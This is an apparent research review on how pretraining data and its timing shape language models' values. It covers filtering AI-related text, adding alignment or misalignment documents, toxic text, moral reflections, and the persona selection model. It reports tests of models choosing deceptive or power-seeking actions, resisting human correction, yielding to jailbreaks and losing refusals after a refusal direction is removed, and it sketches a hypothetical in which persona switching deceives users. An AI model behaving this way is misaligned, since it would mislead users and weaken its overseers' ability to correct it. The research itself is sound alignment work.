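| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

In the base models, removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Adding bad examples made little difference on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues also combined the filter with the good examples, which brought the base model down to 4% on both sets of questions. The filter therefore contributed little once the good examples were added.

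Some of the filter's apparent effect, the gap between 45% and 31%, may come from how the models handled the question format. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one answer position. Because every question appeared with its options in both orders, such a bias pulls the score towards 50%, which is what random guessing would produce. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that. Tice and colleagues did not report a control model trained with a random tenth of its text removed.

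The filtered model still chose the misaligned action in 31% of cases, which suggests that text about AI isn't necessary for such choices. These choices don't necessarily express a preference for misbehaviour, because a model that guessed on 62% of the questions and chose the aligned action on the rest would get the same score. On a separate personality questionnaire, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance than those of the other models. Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI would behave.

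Guessing can't explain the 9% and 6% scores of the model with added alignment documents. Since no documents matched the textbook questions, this model must have learned something more general than a list of answers. It didn't have to generalise very far, though, because a single language model had written both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dangers.

Two other sets of texts about good characters had much less effect on the model's answers than the targeted documents. One rewrote public-domain fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a kind and steadfast AI companion. The other followed a virtuous character through many places and periods. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, or because a model of this size cannot generalise from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions. The targeted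 documents also had little effect on broad personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. If pretraining on them prepared the model to have a generally good character, these tests should have shown more of it.

### The same models after post-training

Tice and colleagues then post-trained every model in the same way, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference optimisation on more than 250,000 pairs of responses. They tested the resulting assistants both without a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) and with one that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

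With that system prompt, the model trained on the alignment documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model, so post-training didn't erase the difference between them. Without a system prompt, post-training lowered the rate of misaligned choices by about 10 points in the unfiltered model, left it unchanged in the filtered one, and raised it from 9% to 13% in the model trained on alignment documents. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which mostly taught the models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, and the test questions, which were about deception and seeking power. Because this post-training hardly addressed the behaviour being tested, the experiment can't show that pretraining matters more than post-training in general.

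The model trained on extra misalignment documents started with the highest rate of misaligned choices, 51%, but surprisingly ended at 21% with the system prompt, well below the unfiltered model. Documents about bad AIs therefore don't simply make a model worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on many examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

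The result may have a more ordinary explanation. The misalignment documents described the same dilemmas as the questions, so the model given these documents may have understood the questions better. The unfiltered model still strongly preferred one answer position after post-training, which would keep its score close to 50%. The result could also be due to chance, because Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. They also could not explain why the misaligned choices of the model given the misalignment documents had already dropped substantially during the first part of midtraining, while it was still training on them.

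They also trained models that received the documents late, either only during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of text at the end. The figures are for the article questions, with no system prompt after post-training.

| Documents | When the model processed them | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alignment | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Alignment | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
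| Alignment | Final billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misalignment | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misalignment | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misalignment | Final billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Documents added late in training changed the base models more than documents spread throughout it. Late misalignment documents raised the rate far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the models were still worse than the unfiltered one after post-training. The surprising improvement therefore occurred only when the model processed these documents throughout pretraining. For alignment documents, the final rates of 13.2% and 15.2% are close, although the second model processed less than a tenth as many.

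The models in this comparison differed in more than timing. The documents made up about 1% of the text when Tice and colleagues spread them throughout training or midtraining, but half of the text when they added them in the final billion tokens. The models trained on them throughout also processed about eleven times as many tokens of them as the models that received them late. A developer can conclude that a late dose works nearly as well for the alignment documents, but can't tell from these results whether the same dose would have a different effect at a different time.

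The benefit had limits. All four original models were susceptible to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports, no version of the pretraining text protected them consistently. By contrast, after harmless further training on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, each model kept roughly the rate it had at the end of post-training.

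A base model can also reach low rates without the added documents. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of about the same size that weren't trained on these documents, chose the misaligned action 17% and 15% of the time without a system prompt. This isn't a controlled comparison, because these models differ from Tice and colleagues' in many other ways, including much more training.

Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. The questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, and models of this size aren't capable enough for realistic tests with tools and long tasks. The paper's error margins cover variation between prompt wordings but not between training runs, which cost roughly $35,000 each. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested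 these documents on larger models, followed by extensive reinforcement learning. The differences persisted on multiple-choice questions and in several chat settings, but not consistently when the models worked as agents.

### When harmful text helps

The idea that a model might benefit from bad examples predates these experiments. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of handling undesirable pretraining text, such as insults, private information and faulty code. In the most successful method, conditional training, the model trained on all the text, with each piece marked to show how well it matched human preferences. Users then ask the model for text of the well-rated kind.

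*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares five methods for reducing undesirable output during pretraining, including conditional training and simple filtering. Conditional training did best overall, cutting undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, though filtering gave better results on one programming test. Conditional training also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by corrective fine-tuning. A model can evidently learn from bad text without imitating it by default, if the data distinguishes it from good text.

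Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text helps even without such marks. They trained models with about 1 billion weights on a fixed set of cleaned web pages, and added text from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, in amounts ranging from 0 to 25% of the total. They trained two models at each level. The base models trained with some 4chan text wrote more toxic continuations than those trained with none, but they were also better at detecting toxicity, and their toxicity was easier to remove.

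Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity, and it usually stores more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. The overlap between two directions v₁ and v₂, each of length 1, is the absolute value of their dot product, |v₁ · v₂|. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept. For N concepts in M dimensions, with N greater than M, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)). With 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, that is about 0.43.

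In a very small network with these dimensions, a rare pattern was more entangled than common ones, and it became less entangled as Li and colleagues added examples of it. They think the same happens to toxicity. If a model has processed little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with directions for unrelated things, so pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs those. There is some support for this in the larger models, where simple classifiers that read the internal activity recognised toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one.

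Li and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. One was steering, which shifts the network's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text, without changing its weights. The table shows the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of continuations of prompts about minorities and other groups.

| Method | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---:|---:|
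| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

This experiment has all four combinations of base model and later treatment, so it can show whether one changes the effect of the other. Preference optimisation lowered toxicity by about 2.5 points in the clean model and 22 points in the model trained on toxic text. The clean model's reduction was also proportionally smaller, so the difference doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The contrast was weaker with supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering damaged general text prediction in both models, and more so in the toxic-trained one. But medium steering of the toxic-trained model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean model, and gave a lower toxicity score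 (8.2 compared with 19.8).

Li and colleagues' result is better evidence than Tice and colleagues' filtering result that pretraining prepares a model for post-training, as the staged mapping proposes, because a model trained without toxic text responded less to ordinary post-training. That model seems to have lacked a clear concept of toxicity, which post-training could otherwise have used to discourage it. The comparison with deprived kittens goes no further, because Li and colleagues didn't test whether the clean model would catch up if it processed toxic text later or had more post-training. The benefit of including toxic text peaked at around 10 to 15% of the training data, depending on the method. The models and their training sets were small, and an automatic scoring service judged the toxicity.

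In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried rewriting harmful text as an alternative to deleting it or leaving it unchanged. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which somebody refuses a harmful request, then rewrote these dialogues as articles on ethics, which they call moral education.

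They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on successively richer mixtures of text. All the models then received post-training that included examples of refusal, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics. Nearly all of them refused harmful requests right after the safety training, and differences between them appeared only once the fine-tuning had weakened that training. The figures are the rates at which the models complied with harmful requests after the fine-tuning.

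| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance |
|---|---:|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. They compare their method to raising children, who usually meet difficult subjects first at home or in the classroom. This comparison inspired the design, but the results don't test it. The model trained on only the safest pages also lost factual coverage, which could account for a five-point difference. The later improvements come from adding good examples as well as from keeping difficult subjects. Refusal dialogues resemble the data developers normally use in post-training, so part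 of the gain may come simply from having more of that data.

Maini and colleagues also used a method related to conditional training, scattering a warning marker through harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote a response, a search procedure discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Harmful compliance fell to about 8%, compared with around 30% when the marker was introduced only during fine-tuning. Young describes a similar later experiment with a model of 120 billion weights. Its midtraining documents described AIs that misbehave only in a special mode signalled by a new token, and the model generalised the misbehaviour selectively. What a document links bad behaviour to can therefore matter as much as whether the behaviour appears in it.

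### Why facts are easier to delete than values

Filtering works much better for removing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size as those of Tice and colleagues, after removing text related to dangerous biology from the training data. Their simplest filter deleted about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models with four-option questions about harmless knowledge that correlates with the dangerous kind, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. An unfiltered model answered about 43% correctly and a filtered one 34%, where guessing would give 25%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed the models' general abilities.

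Even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, the models resisted recovering the knowledge far better than models protected only by post-training. This doesn't mean that the filtered models had missed a sensitive period, because learning many precise facts takes a lot of text at any stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues also didn't compare how fast the filtered models learned these facts with how fast an ordinary model learns equally unfamiliar ones. Like the rat that has never visited a burrow, the filtered models lacked particular information but could use it well when a passage in the prompt supplied it.

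O'Brien and colleagues noticed the conflict with the studies of toxic text and proposed an explanation. Precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of its sources. Propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, don't require precise knowledge. A model can be rude using words it learned from polite text, and it can comply with a harmful request the same way it complies with a harmless one.

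O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to sway with a prompt containing several examples of compliance. A few examples can show a model how to respond, but they can't teach it a body of science. O'Brien and colleagues point out that they tested only one pair of small models.

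Removing facts also differs from removing values in what is left afterward. A filter aimed at a fact, such as the melting point of a metal, can succeed by leaving the model able only to guess. Filtering text about a value doesn't leave a similar gap in behavior, because a model that acts as an assistant has to be more or less honest and more or less compliant in every conversation. If the text that would have shaped one of these tendencies is missing, other text or later training shapes it. Deleting examples of lying therefore doesn't produce honesty, and it may remove the contrast that helps a model distinguish honesty from lying.

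Filtering out knowledge doesn't seem to interfere with value training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports no harm to alignment, and its results suggest that filtering and refusal training can reinforce each other. Developers still combine filtering with value training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information before pretraining, and used separate fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model its principles.

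The distinction between knowledge and propensity doesn't explain everything. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, the base model made fewer misaligned choices, whereas Maini and colleagues' model became slightly worse without harmful text. Maini and colleagues deleted examples of harm in general, while Tice and colleagues deleted descriptions of the character they asked the model to play. What AIs are supposed to be like is partly a matter of knowledge, and a base model that answers as an AI may be reporting that knowledge. This would explain why Tice and colleagues' filter clearly affected the base model, and why the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 14 points to 4 after post-training gave both of them another source of information about how an assistant behaves.

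## Whether early training is a sensitive period for values

Tice and colleagues compared documents introduced early and late in training, but couldn't isolate the effect of timing because the amounts also differed. The first cleaner tests of timing used image-recognition networks, where the analogy with kittens is closest.

### Blurred pictures and second languages

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network to sort small photographs into categories, but blurred every picture for the first part of training, much as a cataract would. However long the blur lasted, the network then made 160 passes through the sharp pictures, as many as a comparison network trained only on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered and made up to three times as many errors as the comparison network.

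They also blurred the training images for 40 passes, starting at different points in the run. The blur did the most harm when it began at around pass 30, while the network was improving quickly, and little or none when it began late. The results resemble those from kittens that had one eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages. Moving the blur is a good test for a sensitive period because its length stays the same and only its timing changes.

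The network soon recovered after training on upside-down pictures or shuffled category labels. Pure noise did less lasting harm than blur, probably because a network learns nothing about pictures from noise but learns from blur that they have no fine detail. Values may be more like labels than fine detail, since they concern what a model does with things it already recognises. If so, the image results give no reason to expect a sensitive period for values, though an image classifier is very different from a chatbot.

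Achille and colleagues also found a possible counterpart to the rise and fall in synapses. They measured how strongly the network's answers depended on its weights, using the trace of the Fisher information, tr(F) = E‖∇log p(y|x)‖². This is the average squared sensitivity of the network's log-probabilities to small changes in its weights. The trace rose steeply early in training and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving. The network's vulnerability to blur followed much the same curve.

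Language learning is a closer comparison for chatbots. People usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood. Adults rarely forget their first language even if they stop hearing it, but children can. French families adopted some Korean-born children who no longer recognised Korean as adults, though they had lived in Korea for up to eight years before that.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in small models of about 130 million weights, trained on 600 million tokens of English and as many of German or Finnish. Some models alternated between two languages from the start, while others finished German or Finnish before they began English. The late starters learned English at least as well as the others, which is the opposite of what happens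 in people. They also lost nearly all of their first language once training on it stopped, even when they trained eight times as long on each language.

To produce a more human pattern, Constantinescu and colleagues had to reduce the models' plasticity deliberately. They used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the second language + λ × penalty for changing the weights

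The penalty is larger for weights that matter more to the first language, as estimated by the Fisher information. A large λ preserved the first language but almost prevented the models from learning English, and a small λ had the opposite effect. At the intermediate value chosen, the models kept part of their first language but learned English less well, and extra training didn't help much. Learning a first language evidently doesn't have to end the sensitive period for learning a second, at least in models like these.

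### How a training schedule can imitate a sensitive period

Constantinescu and colleagues restarted the learning rate when the models switched languages, as developers commonly do before fine-tuning, and they caution that this may have made the models unusually adaptable.

In the simplest form of training, each update changes the weights by Δw = −η∇L, where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Developers usually lower η as training continues, because smaller steps help a network converge. If η has fallen to a twentieth of its original value, an update with the same gradient moves the weights only a twentieth as far. Early text can therefore seem more influential than late text even if the network is equally able to learn from both.

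Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% with each pass, dropping below 0.005 after 100 passes. The lasting damage appeared again. But it almost disappeared when Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 on switching to sharp pictures, and smaller resets helped less.

A falling learning rate can't be the whole cause, because Achille and colleagues also found lasting damage with a constant rate. Learning itself can entrench weights. For example, in early models of word learning, the activity of individual units moved towards its extremes as training went on. These units then changed little, even when the network made a large error. Pawlak's result suggests that large steps can get a network out of at least some such states.

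A higher learning rate was less effective at repairing the damage when Pawlak had degraded the pictures in only some categories early in training. The network later confused those categories with the others, even where its overall accuracy remained high. If early training had a similar lasting effect on one of a language model's values, an average score across many values could hide it.

A training schedule can also favour late text. What a model learns near the end of pretraining is less likely to be overwritten, because little text follows it and the updates are small by then. A comparison of early and late text is therefore subject to at least two opposing biases.

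A learning rate schedule is a reasonable counterpart to the chemical signals that help time an animal's sensitive periods. But a developer can raise the learning rate again, so a sensitive period that ends only because the rate fell doesn't limit what later training could achieve.

### The proposal to raise models

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that developers teach values too late. They suggest that the window for robust alignment may already have closed by the time post-training begins. They propose rewriting the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I" whose values are present from the first token.

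In Aydin and colleagues' example, *Moby Dick* would begin with the "I" saying it is reading the book today. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The "I" would join conversations as a student, friend or relative, and would learn simple definitions of honesty before hard cases in journalism and medicine. Aydin and colleagues expect that if a model acquires all its knowledge through the same "I", its skills will be harder to use against its values.

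They acknowledge several difficulties. Somebody has to choose the values before training starts, and companies may prefer a base model that they can adapt to many purposes. Only another language model could rewrite so much text, and they consider the values of existing models superficial. They reply that such a model can still teach well if nobody is trying to manipulate it.

Aydin and colleagues compare their method, which was only a proposal in 2025, to bringing up a child, but they caution against relying too much on the comparison. Such a model would only be imitating a child, which is the objection Byrnes made to Viteri. But a stable imitation of a well-brought-up character could be enough in practice.

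### Moral comments on web pages

Three of its authors later supervised a test of two of its ideas, using a first-person voice and starting early. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short moral reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents. They chose every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. The classifier was crude. When another AI model rechecked 975 documents with the most severe rating, it agreed with the rating for about 2.7% of them and considered 61% benign.

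Each reflection interrupted a document at a random point with a first-person response to the preceding text, written in light of a constitution whose 35 articles cover topics such as honesty, harm, autonomy and power. An AI model wrote the reflections, which averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. A special marker preceded each reflection, and the same marker later opened the assistant's answers in post-training.

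Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a 3-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens and five of a 1.7-billion-weight model on 100 billion. For each model, one version trained on ordinary text, and another learned nothing from documents rated as harmful. Of the other three, one had the reflections throughout pretraining, one had them only in the final stage, and one combined both schedules. The first two of these three learned from the same reflections in the same amount, which removes the difference in dose that complicated Tice and colleagues' comparison.

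All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the voice of the reflections. Minder and colleagues tested them in three areas:

- **The constitution.** Each of 678 questions offers four plausible actions, of which one complies with the constitution. In one, the organiser of a composting scheme can give residents the facts about landfill or use pressure, such as shaming households that haven't joined.
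- **Dilemmas for an AI.** Each offers two actions, at least one of them risky. An AI might discover fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, for example, and either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug.
- **Jailbreaks.** These are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request.

The first two tests measured which option a model assigned the highest probability. Minder and colleagues changed the order of the options to cancel out position effects, because their small models otherwise chose the first letter on the constitution questions about 95% of the time.

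### What the early reflections changed

The models with reflections throughout pretraining did best on the constitution and the dilemmas, and the table shows their lead in percentage points. Late reflections made little difference.

| Test | Over late reflections, smaller model | Over late reflections, larger model | Over no reflections, smaller model | Over no reflections, larger model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
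| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | 4 | 19 | 2 | 18 |
| Hardest constitution questions | 7 | 14 | 6 | 18 |

On the full set of constitution questions, models trained with reflections throughout scored about 11 percentage points higher than models without reflections at both sizes. At the larger size, the model with reflections answered 66.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for the model without them.

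The growing lead on dilemmas is encouraging for early training, but there are only two model sizes to compare, and the larger models were also trained on five times as much text. The smaller models may have been too weak for the tests. The smaller ordinary model answered 26% of the constitution questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, so part of the growth could reflect models becoming able to answer such questions at all.

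Early reflections also changed which values the larger models put first. Those with reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest in the dilemmas, while the others favoured learning and creativity. Minder and colleagues compared these rankings with one that another AI model had derived from the constitution. The two models with early reflections agreed with 75% and 65% of its comparisons between values, and the other three with 28 to 32% (chance would give 50%). With only 16 values to rank, none of these figures differs significantly from chance on its own. The smaller models showed no such change.

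The one exception was in dilemmas about whether an AI should resist human correction, where the ordinary model made the fewest risky choices. This matters because developers would rely on a model accepting correction to fix other mistakes in its values.

Timing affected jailbreak resistance differently. All three kinds of reflection training increased resistance, but late reflections worked at least as well as reflections throughout. If pretraining has a sensitive period, it doesn't cover every part of alignment.

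### Why the advantage needed matching post-training

Before post-training, the early reflections had produced little visible change. The larger "throughout" model answered 52.1% of the constitution questions correctly and the ordinary model 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points. After identical post-training, the gaps were 11.5 points on the constitution questions and 18.2 points on the dilemmas.

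The content of the post-training also mattered. Minder and colleagues repeated it with the same requests but the original answers from public datasets, which weren't in the voice of the reflections. The large advantage on the dilemmas did not appear, although the constitution scores depended less on whether the answers matched that voice. An ordinary base model also gained much less from the matching answers. Most of the improvement on the dilemmas therefore required both the early reflections and the matching post-training, as the staged mapping would predict. Minder and colleagues call this persona binding and connect it with the idea that post-training selects a character the base model has already learned.

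Minder and colleagues also tested whether something learned only in pretraining could appear in the assistant's answers. The post-training answers cite articles of the constitution by number. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited it, post-trained the models again, and gave them requests to which the article was relevant. The throughout model still cited these articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never cited them.

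The ordinary model could not have succeeded, because it had not been trained on those articles. The result shows that the assistant can use what the base model learned from the reflections, but being able to cite an article is closer to having knowledge than to holding a value. The result also provides little evidence about timing without a comparison with the late model.

### Values and refusals under disturbance

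Minder and colleagues then tried to disrupt the finished models, first by replacing the usual conversation format with a plain one. In a separate test, they removed the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which disables refusal. Each change largely destroyed every model's resistance to jailbreaks. Answers about values hardly changed with the new format, and the models with early reflections kept their lead in both tests.

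Further training had a similar effect. After fine-tuning on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, the models complied with 20 to 60% of plainly harmful requests, up from about 2%. Their scores on values also fell, but the models with early reflections remained ahead. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training restored most of what the models had lost.

Minder and colleagues conclude that values lie deeper than refusals. That may be right, but they measured the two differently. To refuse, a model has to write a whole response, whereas the value tests only require it to assign a higher probability to one option than to another. After the chemistry training, the models had partly lost the ability to answer with a single letter, so Minder and colleagues had to reword the constitution questions. A model's preference between written options might survive training that would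 change what it does in a conversation.

Varying the mixture of post-training data gives better support for a difference between the two. Raising the share of safety examples from 0% to 60% made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, with most of the gain coming from the first 5%. It had little effect on the value tests, where the models with early reflections scored highest at every level.

### Was it the timing?

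The models given reflections throughout pretraining kept receiving them until the end, so the experiment compares spreading reflections out with saving them for the end. Nobody compared a model given reflections only in the first tenth of training with one given them only in the last tenth. Without something like Achille and colleagues' moving window, the results can't show that early training is a sensitive period.

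The late models also learned under different conditions. Their learning rate fell steadily to zero during the stage with the reflections, while the throughout models saw most of their reflections at the full rate. In the late stage, Minder and colleagues also calculated the loss only on the reflections, since the models had already learned from the surrounding documents. In a separate experiment with the smaller model, they kept the reflections throughout pretraining but stopped the model from learning from the harmful documents, and the advantage on the constitution questions nearly disappeared. Perhaps a model has to learn the document and the reflection together, in which case late reflections might work better if the loss included the documents too.

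One result is hard to explain by the learning rate alone. Two models went through the same late stage, but only one had already been trained on reflections. The late stage lowered that model's rate of risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9%, even before post-training, and had little effect on the other model. The earlier reflections seem to have prepared the model to learn from the later ones. However, this model also processed every reflection twice, so the extra exposure may explain the difference instead. As with Tice and colleagues' models, there was only one training run of each kind, and the reported margins of error don't include differences between runs.

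### Why late documents worked in another trial

Tice and colleagues found that late alignment documents worked nearly as well as early ones. Model size probably doesn't explain this. Their models had 6.9 billion weights, and if the benefit of an early start keeps growing with size, it should have been larger in those models than in smaller ones.

The content of the documents is a more likely explanation. Tice and colleagues' documents closely matched the test questions, so a model could learn from them late in training what an AI is supposed to do, as it might learn any other fact. Minder and colleagues' reflections were comments on ordinary web pages, and the models had to extend them to dilemmas about AI that the reflections never targeted. Models may generalise in this way only if the reflections accompany a wide range of text while the model is still learning from it.

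Even within a single experiment, results depended on the test, since late reflections were enough for jailbreaks but not for the dilemmas. Recency could explain part of this. Minder and colleagues suspect that reflections shortly before post-training strengthen the refusals that post-training teaches, and Tice and colleagues' late documents also came just before post-training. But recency would also have favoured late reflections on the dilemmas, where they failed.

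Post-training may matter more than any of these. The early reflections lost their large advantage on the dilemmas when the post-training didn't match them. Tice and colleagues' post-training didn't match their documents either, so both experiments may have found little effect of timing under similar conditions. To check this, researchers could train a model on Tice and colleagues' documents using Minder and colleagues' schedule, then add post-training that matches the documents.

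### When to add safety data and specialist text

Introducing safety material at the very start of pretraining isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the rewritten pages, refusals and warning markers from Maini and colleagues' work. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced this material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model was trained only on safe pages.

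With ordinary text generation, the models that began after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, both as base models and after post-training. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at around 20% was best. But with the search procedure based on the warning markers, the models that had the markers from the beginning did best on the standard tests. Simple classifiers could also separate safe from harmful text more easily using these models' internal activity. The marker is probably more reliable when it has been associated with harmful text for longer.

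Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before it learns about safety. But models that started safety training earlier also saw more safety data. Sam and colleagues argue that the amount of data can't fully explain the results, because more of it didn't consistently produce a safer model. The amount could still explain them, since a moderate amount can be better than either extreme, as Li and colleagues found with toxic text. Delaying safety training also delayed the models' first exposure to harmful subjects, so the timing of safety training wasn't the only thing that changed.

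Research on specialist knowledge suggests another reason spreading text out can help. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. Some models were trained on this material only in fine-tuning, while others were also trained on it throughout pretraining, where it made up as much as 5% of the text. With about 300 million tokens of material in each field, the models that also had it in pretraining predicted unseen examples 0.8 to 2% better after fine-tuning and kept more of their general knowledge. In music, where Baek and colleagues tested several model sizes, the benefit grew with size up to the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

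They attribute the benefit mainly to less overfitting, where a model memorises its examples instead of learning something more general. In fine-tuning, a model trains only on the specialist text and soon starts to memorise it. In pretraining, the surrounding general text slows memorisation, so a model can go over the specialist text more than 30 times and still improve. This explanation does not require a sensitive period.

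The same explanation correctly predicts that starting early backfires when there is too little material. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding them during the last tenth of a long pretraining run worked better than repeating them from the beginning. With 3 million, even adding them late led to severe overfitting. A developer teaching values from a short constitution and a few hundred stories might face the same problem. Minder and colleagues largely avoided it by generating more than 51 million separate reflections.

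## Post-training as a cue that selects a prepared character

The early reflections that Minder and colleagues used had most of their effect only when matching post-training followed. One possible reason is that post-training selects a character the base model can already simulate, rather than building the assistant's character from nothing. In that case, a small amount of post-training could bring out many traits that none of its examples contain.

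### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give this idea a name and a fairly full statement, though they credit several earlier writers with its substance. Their argument has four steps:

1. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, much of it about people. Suppose a story describes a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue it well, the model has to represent what he wants and what she doesn't know. From many such texts it learns to simulate a huge range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
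2. Developers format a chat as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. To a base model, the assistant is one more character whose lines it has to predict, and that character could be helpful, rude or manipulative.
3. Post-training examples then work as evidence about the assistant. If the assistant answers a request in a certain way, personas that would have answered like that become more probable, and the others become less so.
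4. The result is still a range of possible assistants. The conversation itself provides further evidence, so the same model can behave quite differently after a long and strange exchange.

Marks and colleagues recommend predicting how the finished model will behave by asking what sort of person would have given the answers it was trained on. Their view also allows for post-training to teach new things. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows the syntax that Claude uses to operate software tools, so Claude has to learn it later.

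Some of the evidence comes from odd generalisation. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. A person who used those names would probably have lived then, although nothing in the list of names implies that the model should answer other questions this way.

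Other evidence comes from behaviour that developers are unlikely to have rewarded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. This shows that such material stays available after post-training, but it is weak evidence about Claude's ordinary character, since the researchers' opening words strongly suggested a sinister secret.

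Measurements inside the network provide more direct evidence. Marks and colleagues describe a study that found an "assistant axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that separates typical assistant behaviour from other kinds. The same axis exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training apparently moves the model to one end of a scale that pretraining created. But Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding what a model has kept from pretraining than what it has learned since, which would make the evidence for this view look stronger than it is.

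### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. On one extreme view, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and all goals belong to the simulated character. On the opposite view, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the assistant as a mask. People who hold this second view often draw the network as a shoggoth, a monster with tentacles.

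Post-training might add a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to simulate. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives its users even though neither character lies, so studying the characters wouldn't reveal the deception.

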